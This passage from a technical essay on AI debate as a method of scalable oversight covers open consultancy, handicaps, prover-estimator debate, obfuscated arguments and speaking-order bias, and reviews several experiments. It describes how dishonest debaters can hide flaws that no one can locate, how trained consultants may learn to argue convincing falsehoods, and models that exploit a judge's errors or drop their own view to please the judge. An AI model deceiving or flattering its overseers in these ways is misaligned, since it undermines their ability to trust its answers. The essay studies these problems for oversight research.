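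Letting a debater choose which answer to argue preserves the advantage of arguing the true one. If A beats B in 75% of debates, a debater who wants to win will choose A, so its choice is a forecast of the verdict. The choice gives less information than a price would, since a debater picks A whether A wins 51% or 99% of the time.

Roger's open consultancy applies this idea to a single model. In ordinary consultancy, an organiser assigns an expert model a random answer, the expert argues for it, and a less knowledgeable judge estimates the probability that the answer is right. In open consultancy, the expert picks the answer. Its reward is the judge's probability for that answer, so it learns to choose whichever answer it can make more convincing. After training, the organiser accepts the expert's choice without asking the judge.

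Suppose the best case for the correct answer earns a rating of 80% and the best case for the wrong one earns 70%. A judge who hears one of these cases at random will accept it, and so will be right half the time. An expert who knows both ratings will always choose the correct answer. If the ratings are swapped, the expert will always choose the wrong one.

Roger argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate, particularly when the expert doesn't know exactly what will convince the judge. In one example, the expert must support its answer with quotations, not knowing that the judge reads only Spanish. Few of the texts are in Spanish, so the judge has to guess in most debates. An open consultant still does best by always arguing for the truth, in case the judge understands the quotation. Because an open consultant chooses its answer, it can also do a long calculation first and argue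 for the result. A debater with an assigned answer has less reason to do this, since half the time the calculation would support its opponent.

Akbir Khan, a debate researcher, objected in the comments that an argument's persuasiveness depends on whether anyone replies to it. A model can write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one of them may accept it. Debate helps because the judge sees both and has to compare them. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but thought that experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter.

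Another commenter pointed out that debaters can be trained in the same way. The reward for winning would also train the model to choose an answer, and it would debate its first choice against the answer it rated next most likely to win. The organiser could also show the judge each answer's predicted chance of winning. This would give the judge the same information as the size of a handicap, but without a handicap to offset it.

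### Early results with open choice

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which only one debater, the protagonist, argues for its preferred answer. They tested both on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and consultant and four models as judges. In some sets, the judge couldn't see the article that contained the answer. In the others, which were either text-only or included images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

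The protagonist's answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so training it on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. Judges in open debate sided with the protagonist less often, and were slightly less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

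Because the protagonist was usually right, small losses on its correct answers can outweigh large gains on its mistakes. On the text questions without a hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on its correct choices cancels a gain of about five points on its wrong ones. The equivalent gain is about 2.4 points on image questions and over seven on hidden-article questions. This helps explain why open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts overall on the hidden-article questions. Kenton and colleagues think catching the stronger model's errors may matter most for training, which is a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy on its correct choices.

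The results provide little evidence about strategic choice, though, because the protagonist never made one. The researchers reused debates with assigned answers, and labelled as protagonist the debater whose answer matched the one the model chose when asked the question directly. The protagonist therefore argued for what it apparently believed, even if the other answer would have been easier to defend. The researchers used the same kind of selection for the consultants' answers.

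In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' work, Roger wanted to see what happens when training rewards a consultant for being convincing and lets it pick its side. It might keep arguing for what it believes, or learn to pick falsehoods that are easier to argue convincingly. There are hints of both. All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated did better with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so honesty should often be rewarded. But in the earlier experiment on moral questions, models often dropped their own view to suit the judge described to them.

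In the later debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the second debater also has a choice, since the critic may agree with the solution. With the three pairs of models for which this helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than in open consultancy and rejected about as many of the correct ones. The June 2026 version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics problems. The judge's accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in five of eight combinations of models and tasks and did not change significantly in the other three.

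Much of the benefit seems to come from the critic's choice of position. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge labelled 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly approved whatever the critic decided. That works well if the critic is honest and better informed than the judge, as these untrained critics usually were. But a critic trained to win might choose its position for reasons other than believing it.

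### What free choice does to training

If the debaters must defend different answers, whoever picks first has a large advantage. Suppose Alice always picks first and t is 1.10. She takes the easier answer and wins 75% of debates. Bob always has the harder answer, so he gets a lot of practice at defending a weak case, while Alice gets little. If the easier answer is usually the true one, Bob mostly practices arguing for falsehoods. Irving and colleagues hoped to avoid this kind of training by letting both debaters choose their answers.

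If two copies of one model took turns picking first, their winnings would even out, but the model would still learn to defend easy answers when it picks first and hard ones when it picks second. Arnesen and colleagues also trained copies of one model against each other on opposing answers. If the organiser assigns opposing answers at random, the model practises defending both easy and hard ones from either position.

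A different drawback of letting the debaters pick the same answer is that nobody may defend the alternative. On Kenton and colleagues' text questions without a hidden article, the model's direct answer was wrong 16% of the time. Two copies that both argued for what they believed would often make the same mistake, and the judge would hear no case for the truth. A debater that cared only about winning would have a reason to switch to the true answer if it noticed that answer was easier to defend.

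Elasky and colleagues gave up on debates in which both models propose a solution. If the judge rates each model only on the quality of its final answer, neither has a reason to engage with the other's arguments. For future training of a solver and a critic, they suggest giving no reward when the two agree, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose. This would discourage lazy agreement, but it requires a way to find out that both were wrong. That is easy for code that a program can test, but much harder for the questions people would most want debated.

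Free choice also makes results more predictable. As Alice gets better at picking the winning answer, her win rate might rise from 75% to 95%, and the model would then learn little from most debates about which arguments work. A handicap would bring the win rate back to 50%, but trainers can get much the same benefit without changing the verdict if they subtract the expected win rate from the reward, as is standard. If a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and A is expected to win 75% of the time, the debater arguing A gets 0.25 for winning and −0.75 for losing, while the one arguing B gets 0.75 for winning and −0.25 for losing. Both average zero at the expected win rates, so a debater gains on average only by arguing better than expected.

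Trainers should use this adjusted reward only to train the arguments. If they also used it to train the choice of answer, A and B would earn the same reward on average, and a debater would have no reason to choose the true answer. To train that choice, trainers need to reward the debater for winning without subtracting the advantage of the answer it picked.

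## Debates in which the proponent and opponent have different tasks

Alice and Bob have mostly had the same task so far. In the debate protocols with the strongest mathematical guarantees, a proponent builds a case for a claim and an opponent looks for a fault in it. Alice and Bob could still use the pie rule, with one naming a handicap for the proponent and the other choosing a role. But if the proponent has to defend a given claim, choosing a role also means choosing an answer. A handicap that balances the roles would then also offset the advantage of defending the correct answer, so the verdict would no longer indicate which answer is correct.

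### When speaking order is part of the question

Take the claim that there is somewhere good to go on vacation. Alice names a destination x, Bob raises an objection y, and the judge decides whether the destination survives it. Write H(x, y) = 1 if it does. With perfect play, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1,

meaning that there is a destination x such that, for every objection y, x survives y. Irving and colleagues built their complexity argument from formulas like this. Each further statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the same judge settle a harder class of problems. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

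Swapping the speaking order changes the claim being debated. Suppose the only options are Alaska, which is too cold, and Bali, which the judge can't reach without a passport. If Alice has to name one first, she loses, because Bob can object to either. If Bob had to object first, Alice would win, because she could answer "too cold" with Bali and "no passport" with Alaska. But the swapped order tests the much weaker claim that no single objection rules out every option. Debaters who bargained over who speaks first would therefore also be deciding which claim the judge rules on, so in a protocol like this they can only bargain over who plays the proponent.

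### Finding one wrong step in a long calculation

The 2018 argument assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents more realistic protocols, in which an honest debater needs little more effort than the calculation itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs far less. In one version, as in the prime-counting debate, Alice gives the middle state of a calculation and Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until one step remains.

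For example, the rule might be to multiply by 3 and keep the last two digits. Starting from 7, eight steps give 21, 63, 89, 67, 1, 3, 9 and 27. Alice falsely claims that the result is 81.

1. Alice has to give the number after four steps. She gives the true one, 67. Bob has done the calculation himself, so he disputes the second half.
2. Alice says that the number after six steps is 9, because 9 really does lead to 81 in two more steps. The true number is 3, so Bob disputes steps five and six.
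3. Alice says that the number after five steps is 3, which really does lead to 9. Bob disputes step five.
4. The judge multiplies 67 by 3, gets 201, keeps the 1 and sees that Alice's 3 is wrong.

Alice can move the error from one half to the other, but one half always contains it. A calculation with a million steps would take about 20 rounds, and the judge would still check only one step. If her claim were true, she could give the correct number every time, and Bob would find no error.

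The steps can also be human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the literature and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. She must estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. Bob can accept her estimate or stop the debate. If he stops it, the organiser asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

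### What a handicap does to completeness and soundness

Two numbers measure how reliable a verdict from such a protocol is. Completeness, c, is the minimum probability that an honest proponent wins when the claim is true, whatever the opponent does. Soundness, s, is the highest probability with which the proponent can win when the claim is false and the opponent plays honestly. A low s is good, despite the name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require c to be above one half and s to be below it.

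In the multiplication example, c is 1 and s is 0, so no handicap in log-odds can even out the game. For steps that depend on uncertain human judgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, provided that small shifts in those judgements can't change the outcome much. An organiser can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. In the worst case, the proponent wins exactly 60% of debates with a true claim and 40% with a false one, and the majority verdict from about 130 debates is right 99% of the time.

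Now give the proponent a handicap in the same worst case:

| Handicap for the proponent, in log-odds | Wins with a true claim | Wins with a false claim | Threshold between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 in every debate | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Bargained for each claim | 50% | 50% | None |

A constant handicap of 1 makes the game very uneven, and a judge who still accepted any claim that won most of its debates would accept false ones. The judge can correct for this by raising the threshold to 73%. The gap between true and false claims is still 0.81 in log-odds, so the verdicts are about as informative as before. But the judge must know the handicap, because a win rate of 60% could come from a true claim without a handicap or from a false claim with a handicap of 0.81.

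If the debaters see the claim before they bargain, they will settle on a handicap of about −0.41 when it is true and 0.41 when it is false. The proponent then wins half the time in both cases, so no threshold on the win rate can separate true claims from false ones. The organiser could instead use the judge's verdicts from before the handicap is applied. But if training rewards the handicapped result, a proponent gets as much reward for defending a false claim as a true one.

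The debaters can bargain safely before they see the claim. They would have to agree on a single handicap for all the claims they might get, so c and s would change together and the organiser could adjust the threshold.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the multiplication example, Bob can find the error by redoing the calculation. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which the opponent couldn't find the error. People debated physics problems in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could locate the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

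Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them, and finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that there are none, and supports this with two smaller claims:

- The number has no prime factor below X.
- The number has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without knowing where the factors are. If the honest debater picks one at random, the dishonest debater splits that claim's range again.

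The same trick works outside number theory. A debater defending a false claim F can pick a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and argue for both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first is false, and if A is true, only the second is. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting so that exactly one piece is always false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 pieces, and even the debater who made them doesn't know which one is false.

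A judge can't safely reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest arguments for two of the physics problems. These already had about 30 steps, and a mistake in any of many steps could have ruined the conclusion. A dishonest opponent could say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, just as an honest opponent would say about a dishonest argument on the factors of RSA-2048. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will nearly every step in the dishonest one.

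Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring an argument that the debaters could write out in full, in steps a person could check. This excludes many arguments because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the version people can check may be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Betting against the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier task. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

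1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue for a fixed number of rounds.
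6. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice does, then, respond to a number that Bob has already named. Her payoff in the last round is

a × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability and v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. Alice sets a to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" or 0 for "about right". Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. If Bob says 60% and the true chance is 90%, Alice says "too low". She gains 0.4 nine times out of ten and loses 0.6 once, for an average gain of 0.3, which is exactly the size of Bob's error.

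In earlier rounds there is no verdict, so the score is based on the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and the one implied by his new probabilities for its subclaims. Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of the difference. Later rounds count for more, so that an honest Alice can win back whatever she lost while Bob was telling a consistent lie. At the start, she also gets a small reward that is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely.

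Each bet closely resembles the pie rule. Bob names a price p for a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, and Alice chooses whether to buy or sell. If the claim has probability q of being true, Bob's expected payoff against a well-informed Alice is −|q − p|, so he does best by setting p = q, where Alice gains nothing from either choice.

But Alice chooses only a side of the bet, and remains the prover whichever she takes. She also writes the subclaims and picks which of Bob's prices to bet against, while a chooser in Go has to accept the game as it is. Most importantly, komi changes who wins a game of Go, but Bob's price is his attempt to predict the judge's verdict and doesn't change it. When Alice has no profitable bet, the price is the best available estimate of whether the claim is true, so making her indifferent doesn't destroy that information.

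This also handles the simplest obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these numbers is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She does no better by saying that it is too high. Bob also says that the ten can't all be true together, so he can reject the main claim without knowing where the error is. If he could only give ten separate probabilities, multiplying them would give a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten were true.

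### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The guarantees depend on how fragile Alice's argument is, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number ρ. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most studies say so, and two thirds of them do. For her to lose that majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of those on her side, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If she instead needs every one of 1,000 steps to be right, a single mistake is enough to defeat her argument, and ρ is 1,000.

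An honest Alice with a stable argument and d rounds of splitting has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. For ρ = 4 and d = 2, that is 1/64. If she answers only some share of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can hold her average payoff to that share of 1/64, plus an error that he can shrink with more computing power. The first bound is again completeness and the second soundness, stated for payoffs instead of chances of winning.

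An organiser can therefore judge from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. If a known 0.1 were added to her payoff in every debate, the organiser could subtract it. But an unknown handicap of even 0.02 could hide the whole gap between always right and always wrong, which is about 0.016 in this example.

An honest Alice may lose if she has only a fragile argument, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Barnes argued that anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspicious argument, and that the difficulty was always to accept the honest ones among them. A July 2026 revision of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an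 error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

The proof requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. In the same discussion, Irving said that a stronger Alice could steer the argument in ways that Bob can't defend against. Charlie Steiner also asked there what would happen if human judges always rated cheerful claims as likely. Bob could try to predict their answers, but Alice could then use the inconsistencies in those answers against him. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue.

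The only training experiment so far had poor results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and larger estimators didn't become reliably better calibrated. The provers' average rewards stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

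Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Models this small would probably struggle with any protocol that asks them to break long arguments into parts. Still, the guarantees assume that the debaters find good strategies, and training may not produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any research on overseeing AI systems more capable than people.

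### An unfair game with a useful verdict

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), simplifies Bob's task further. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too fragile, and if he's right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

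In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her. If the majority is really against her, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted on her side, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim by checking one of them at random. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one error would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him reject that argument without checking any.

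With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, Bob has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, so c is 1 and s is 63/64, or 98.4%. This is very unfair to Bob, who can lose nearly every debate even when he's right. But the verdicts are still useful, because a single loss proves that Alice's argument was dishonest or unstable. If her claim were false, she would have less than a 1% chance of winning 293 debates in a row. Checking every subclaim instead would mean checking almost a million, if each split produced 99.

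The guarantee is also stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question instead of on average, and Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on what Alice does.

The organiser could even out this game with a lottery that turns some of Alice's wins into losses. If the debaters bargain over the percentage after Alice has given her answer, they will settle on turning 50% of her wins into losses when her answer is true and about 49% when it is false, so she wins half the time in either case.

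Alice chooses her own answer in this protocol, so the result is better if they bargain over the roles before she chooses. Say they settle on 50%, expecting her to be honest. She then wins 50% of debates if she tells the truth and at most 49.2% if she lies, so the organiser can still learn from her answer. But the lottery halves the penalty for lying, from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8, so training would need many more debates to teach her the difference.

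### Can a handicap make up for a hidden flaw?

It may seem fair to give Bob points when Alice makes an obfuscated argument, because he may have no hope of finishing his search for a flaw. Suppose her case has 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, and Bob can have the judge check ten. If one step is false and neither debater knows which, he finds it about 1% of the time. Alice therefore wins about 99% of debates when her claim is false and 100% when it is true.

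A lottery that turns half of her wins into losses brings these figures down to 49.5% and 50%. This makes the roles almost even, but the judge is no better at telling a false claim from a true one, because the lottery helps Bob just as much when he wrongly attacks a sound argument. The problem is that c and s are so close together, and a handicap can't widen the gap.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on procedures that can learn about a claim only by asking the judge about individual steps. With m such checks, a procedure can't guarantee a difference of more than m/ρ<sup>d</sup> between its chances of accepting a true claim and a false one. In this example, ρ is 1,024 and d, the number of levels, is 1, so ten checks can guarantee a difference of at most 1%. A fixed handicap is a rule for turning the checks into a verdict, so the limit applies to it too.

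The debaters may know more than the judge, as they do with RSA-2048, but bargaining doesn't reveal what they know. If both know that Alice's claim is false, they also know that the judge will almost certainly accept it, so they would agree to cancel 49.5% of her wins, compared with 50% if the claim were true. Inferring from the cancellation rate whether the claim is true would require detecting that half-point difference. The debaters can agree on a fair rate without knowing where the flaw is, but their ignorance keeps the rate from being useful.

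Extra checks would help Bob more than points, because they can reveal evidence. But he would need 512 checks for an even chance of finding the flaw, and every further split doubles that number. If the debaters agreed on the number of checks first, Alice could make the checks nearly useless by splitting her argument a few more times. If they waited until she had written everything out, they would lose the main benefit of exploring only a small part of a long argument. Since neither debater knows how hard the flaw is to find, they could easily misjudge the number by a factor of a thousand.

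In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, a debater could give up a small part of its score to choose which part of the argument to examine next, and the debate ended if neither was willing to. They introduced this rule to stop dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever. It works well if Bob knows where to look, but with an obfuscated argument he would be giving up part of his score for a guess.

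The newer protocols deal with hidden flaws by changing the debaters' tasks. Prover-estimator debate makes Alice look for errors in Bob's probabilities, and Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob reject a fragile argument outright. In both, an honest Alice can lose if her only argument is a long proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give such proofs in a form a computer can check, and debate only the claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

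## Other ways to remove the effect of speaking order

The organiser of an AI debate can restart both models with no memory of what they said and have them debate the same question in the opposite order. Two Go players can swap colours and play again, but they will remember the first game. The organiser can also toss a coin for the order, have the debaters write at the same time, or add a handicap estimated from past debates. Bargaining over a handicap should be compared with these simpler remedies.

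These remedies don't all remove the same advantage. A speaker can benefit from an extra chance to rebut, a last speech that nobody answers, a judge's tendency to stick with the first account (anchoring), or the position of their text on the page.

### Tossing a coin for the order

In the earlier example, Alice argues for the better answer and wins 78% of debates when she speaks second and 61% when she speaks first. If a coin toss decides the order, she wins about 69%. Over many debates, neither she nor Bob gains from the order, but all four sources of advantage still affect each debate. If Alice speaks first on the one question that matters, her chance of winning is 17 percentage points lower than if she had spoken second, and nobody could tell from the verdict that she had been at a disadvantage.

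For measuring an average, a coin toss is nearly always good enough. Over 100 questions, Alice will typically speak first between 45 and 55 times. Five extra debates in the worse position reduce her total by 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 wins, or less than one percentage point, while luck in the verdicts typically moves her win rate by four or five points. This reasoning fails with a handful of questions. Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order across four detective stories, but the two easier stories ended up in the same group.

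*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* recommends judging every question twice, with the answers and the debating order swapped. When the paper used only one order, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that favored first answers would have looked more accurate than it was. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues instead placed the correct answer first or second at random, and tested whether also judging each question in the opposite order helped. It made no significant difference to the judges' average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance.

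Kenton and colleagues also recorded how often each judge chose the first answer. Judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than when they answered questions directly or questioned a single model. Using both orders did not change this preference on average. They concluded that random placement is sufficient, which is right for an experimenter measuring a judge's average accuracy. But someone who has to act on one verdict still has a biased judge, and needs a second verdict to cancel the bias.

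### Running the debate in both orders

A reversed pair of debates works like this:

1. Alice argues for Alaska and speaks first, and Bob argues for Bali.
2. The organiser restarts both debaters. They keep their answers, but Bob now speaks first.
3. The judge scores each debate without having seen the other.
4. The organiser averages Alice's two scores.

Let t be Alice's advantage from having the better answer and b the advantage of speaking second, both in log-odds. Her scores are t − b in the first debate and t + b in the second, so the average is

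½[(t − b) + (t + b)] = t.

Averaging the two log-odds cancels the order effect without anyone having to know its size or direction, which may differ from one question to the next. In the example, the judge gives Alice 61% and then 78%, or 0.45 and 1.25 in log-odds. The average is 0.85, which corresponds to the 70% she would get if order made no difference. All four sources of advantage cancel, as long as each helps Alice and Bob equally.

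Reversed pairs are less useful if the judge only names a winner. Alice then wins both debates 47% of the time, Bob wins both 9% of the time, and they split the other 44%. If the organiser settles each split with a coin toss, Alice wins 69% of the time, the same as in a single debate with a random order, so the second debate adds no accuracy. The second debate helps only if the organiser can leave the split questions open or pass them to a better judge. Alice wins 84% of the pairs that don't split.

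The splits are most informative when the judge is consistent. In the six-pixel game with an uncommitted liar, perfect players would split only the 14.1% of pictures on which speaking order decides the winner. The honest player would win in both orders on 67.4% of all pictures, which is 78% of the pictures that don't split.

Comparing two different models takes four debates, so that each model argues each answer in each position. With only two, one model may have the easier answer. In their 2025 experiment on moral questions, Carro and colleagues ran two debates instead of four, which they describe as an approximation to a real swap. The swap was real only when the two models had chosen opposite stances.

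Irving and colleagues proposed a slightly different version, in which one person judges both debates and says which agent did better overall. They point out that this person has twice as much to absorb. The effect of speaking order in the first debate may also carry over to the second, because someone who has just read the first already knows most of the arguments in the second and may have made up their mind. Using two judges avoids this, but they may disagree only because they have different standards. An AI judge can assess each debate with no memory of the other.

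### Why the judge can't just read the same debate backwards

It would take less computation to hold one sequential debate and show it to the judge twice, the second time with Bob's speech before Alice's in every round, but the reordering could mislead the judge. Suppose Alice says that a trip to Bali won't work because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. After the swap, Bob answers an objection that nobody has raised, and Alice then raises it as if she hadn't heard him. The judge might well conclude that Alice won the point about the passport.

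Rewriting the speeches so that they read smoothly wouldn't help much, because Bob had read Alice's speech before he wrote his own. He would keep the benefit of the extra rebuttal whether his text appeared first or second. To reverse the order of a sequential debate, the organiser has to run it again.

### Having both debaters write at once

In a simultaneous debate of three rounds, Alice and Bob can each answer two of the other's speeches, and both final speeches go unanswered.

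This removes the extra rebuttal and the one-sided last speech, but one debater's text still comes first on the page. A judge may anchor on that text or favour whichever comes first. Neither speech in a round replies to the other, so the debate still makes sense if they are swapped. The organiser can therefore run the debate once, have the judge score it in both orders and average the scores.

The drawback of simultaneous speeches is that debaters have to guess what their opponent will say. Suppose Bob has prepared two misleading points and has room for one in his final speech, while Alice has room to rebut one. If she speaks after him, she rebuts the point he used. If she speaks before him, he uses the point she didn't rebut. If they write at the same time and each picks at random, she rebuts the right one half the time. With perfect players, the result of a simultaneous debate always lies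 between the results of the two sequential debates, but it can depend on luck when theirs wouldn't. Irving and colleagues expected simultaneous debates to be perfectly symmetric but possibly noisier and harder to learn. A ban on new evidence in the final round, like the one in the detective-story debates, would limit the damage from unanswered claims.

When a judge's verdict changes with the page order, the pair can be scored as a tie. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used this rule in an experiment in which a small Gemma model learned to write moral arguments and acted as its own judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 possible pairs in both page orders, making 56 judgements. A tie gives each text the same reward as one win and one loss, so the rule is equivalent to averaging the verdicts from the two orders.

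Judging a debate in both page orders may not require any extra verdicts. An organiser who already collects eight verdicts per debate to get a less noisy score can collect four in each order.

With human judges, swapping the order of the arguments often removes less bias than it appears to. In their October 2026 comparison of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous debates because their earlier work had found a bias towards the second speaker. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, and swapping the arguments in each round produced two versions of each debate, 200 in total. But each human participant judged only one debate, so nobody saw both versions. The swap therefore had the same effect as choosing the order at random for each participant. It balanced the bias on average, but any bias from the page order remained in each person's verdict.

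### Adding a handicap estimated from past debates

An organiser with enough records of debates in which speaking order was random or reversed can estimate the first speaker's advantage in log-odds and subtract it from the first speaker's score in later debates. Go associations did something similar with komi. Like a bargained handicap, this correction needs a judge who gives graded scores.

The statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted to their detective-story verdicts happens to contain such an estimate. It predicts the log-odds that a reader sides with the first speaker as

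α + βX,

where X is 1 if the first speaker used a rhetorical trick, −1 if the second speaker did and 0 if neither did. The constant α is the first speaker's advantage once tricks are accounted for. It came out at 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.66, so the organiser would take 0.45 off the first speaker's score.

Using that number would be unwise. Among the 72 people who read a debate without tricks, 71% sided with the first speaker (0.89 in log-odds), so an organiser who used only their verdicts would choose a handicap twice as large. Either figure could also reflect which stories were easy.

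Even with good data, estimating α takes many debates. For a fairly even contest, the margin of error on α is about 3.9/√n after n debates, so getting within 0.1 takes about 1,500 debates and getting within 0.2 takes almost 400. Those debates have to use the same judge and the same kind of debaters that the organiser plans to use. If training teaches the debaters to make better use of the last word, the organiser will have to collect new data.

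A fixed handicap offsets the combined advantage from all four sources, but only on average across questions. Suppose speaking second gives no advantage on half the questions and an advantage of 0.8 on the other half. A handicap equal to the average, 0.4, then leaves every verdict off by 0.4, in favour of the first speaker in half the cases and the second speaker in the other half.

### What designers do in practice

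*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found that studies in which language models take turns debating rarely controlled for who spoke when, although randomising the order is easy. It reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025, which used 151 different debate designs. Speakers take turns in 42% of the designs, write simultaneously in 47% and mix the two in 8%. The models settle on an answer among themselves in about half of the designs, and a judge decides in 39%.

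Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders for the three agents in their political debates. They settled on having the neutral agent speak first, followed by the Republican and then the Democrat, so that neither partisan could set the tone. Something similar might work before a judge if anchoring is the main problem. In the detective-story debates, the first speaker was also the first to tell readers what had happened. If a model with no side to defend gave a short account first, neither debater would have that opportunity. This wouldn't remove any advantage of speaking last, and somebody would have to check that the account was neutral.

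Training raises a different problem because the speaking order may be part of the task. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments with mathematics problems, one model played both solver and critic, and the solver always went first. Reversing the order would leave the critic with nothing to criticise. Roughly half of each training batch taught the model to solve and half to criticise, so it practised both positions. Practising both doesn't stop the judge from favouring one position, and the researchers kept the game balanced by limiting the critic's word count.

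The way they sampled speeches may also have helped. They froze a debate at a random point and had the model write several alternative versions of the next speech. Many training algorithms reward each version by how it compares with the average of the others, which mostly cancels a constant advantage for the critic. Suppose four critiques of the same solution would win 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% of verdicts from an unbiased judge. A bias of 0.4 in log-odds towards the critic raises these to 50%, 60%, 60% and 69%. The best critique is still about ten points above the average and the worst about ten below, so the rewards are almost the same as they would be without the bias.

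A very large bias does interfere with learning. If the bias is 4 instead of 0.4, all four critiques win between 97% and 99% of verdicts, each less than one percentage point from the average, so the model learns very little from comparing them. Something like this probably happened in the early runs, where the critic came to win on almost every problem. For this sort of training, the organiser mainly has to keep the order effect moderate and doesn't need to remove it exactly.

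Removing the critic also removes the effect of speaking order. Kenton and colleagues tried this by showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and asking which was better. Both texts then serve the same purpose, and the organiser could swap their positions on the page. But the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Making the contest symmetrical does little good if nobody in it points out errors. Elasky and colleagues kept the critic and had the two sides speak simultaneously once the solution was written.

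### How the remedies compare with the pie rule

None of these experiments let the debaters bargain over the order. The table sets the pie rule beside the four remedies, counting the debates and judgements needed for one question:

| Remedy | Debates | Judgements | Effect on a single verdict | Information needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 1 | Still biased | None | No help when one decision matters |
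| Both orders | 2 | 2 | Bias cancels once the organiser averages the scores | None | Win-or-lose verdicts often split |
| Simultaneous statements, page order swapped | 1 | 2 | No extra rebuttal, and page bias cancels in the average | None | Final claims go unanswered |
| Fixed handicap | 1 | 1 | Right only if the question is typical | Hundreds of past debates with the same judge | Goes out of date |
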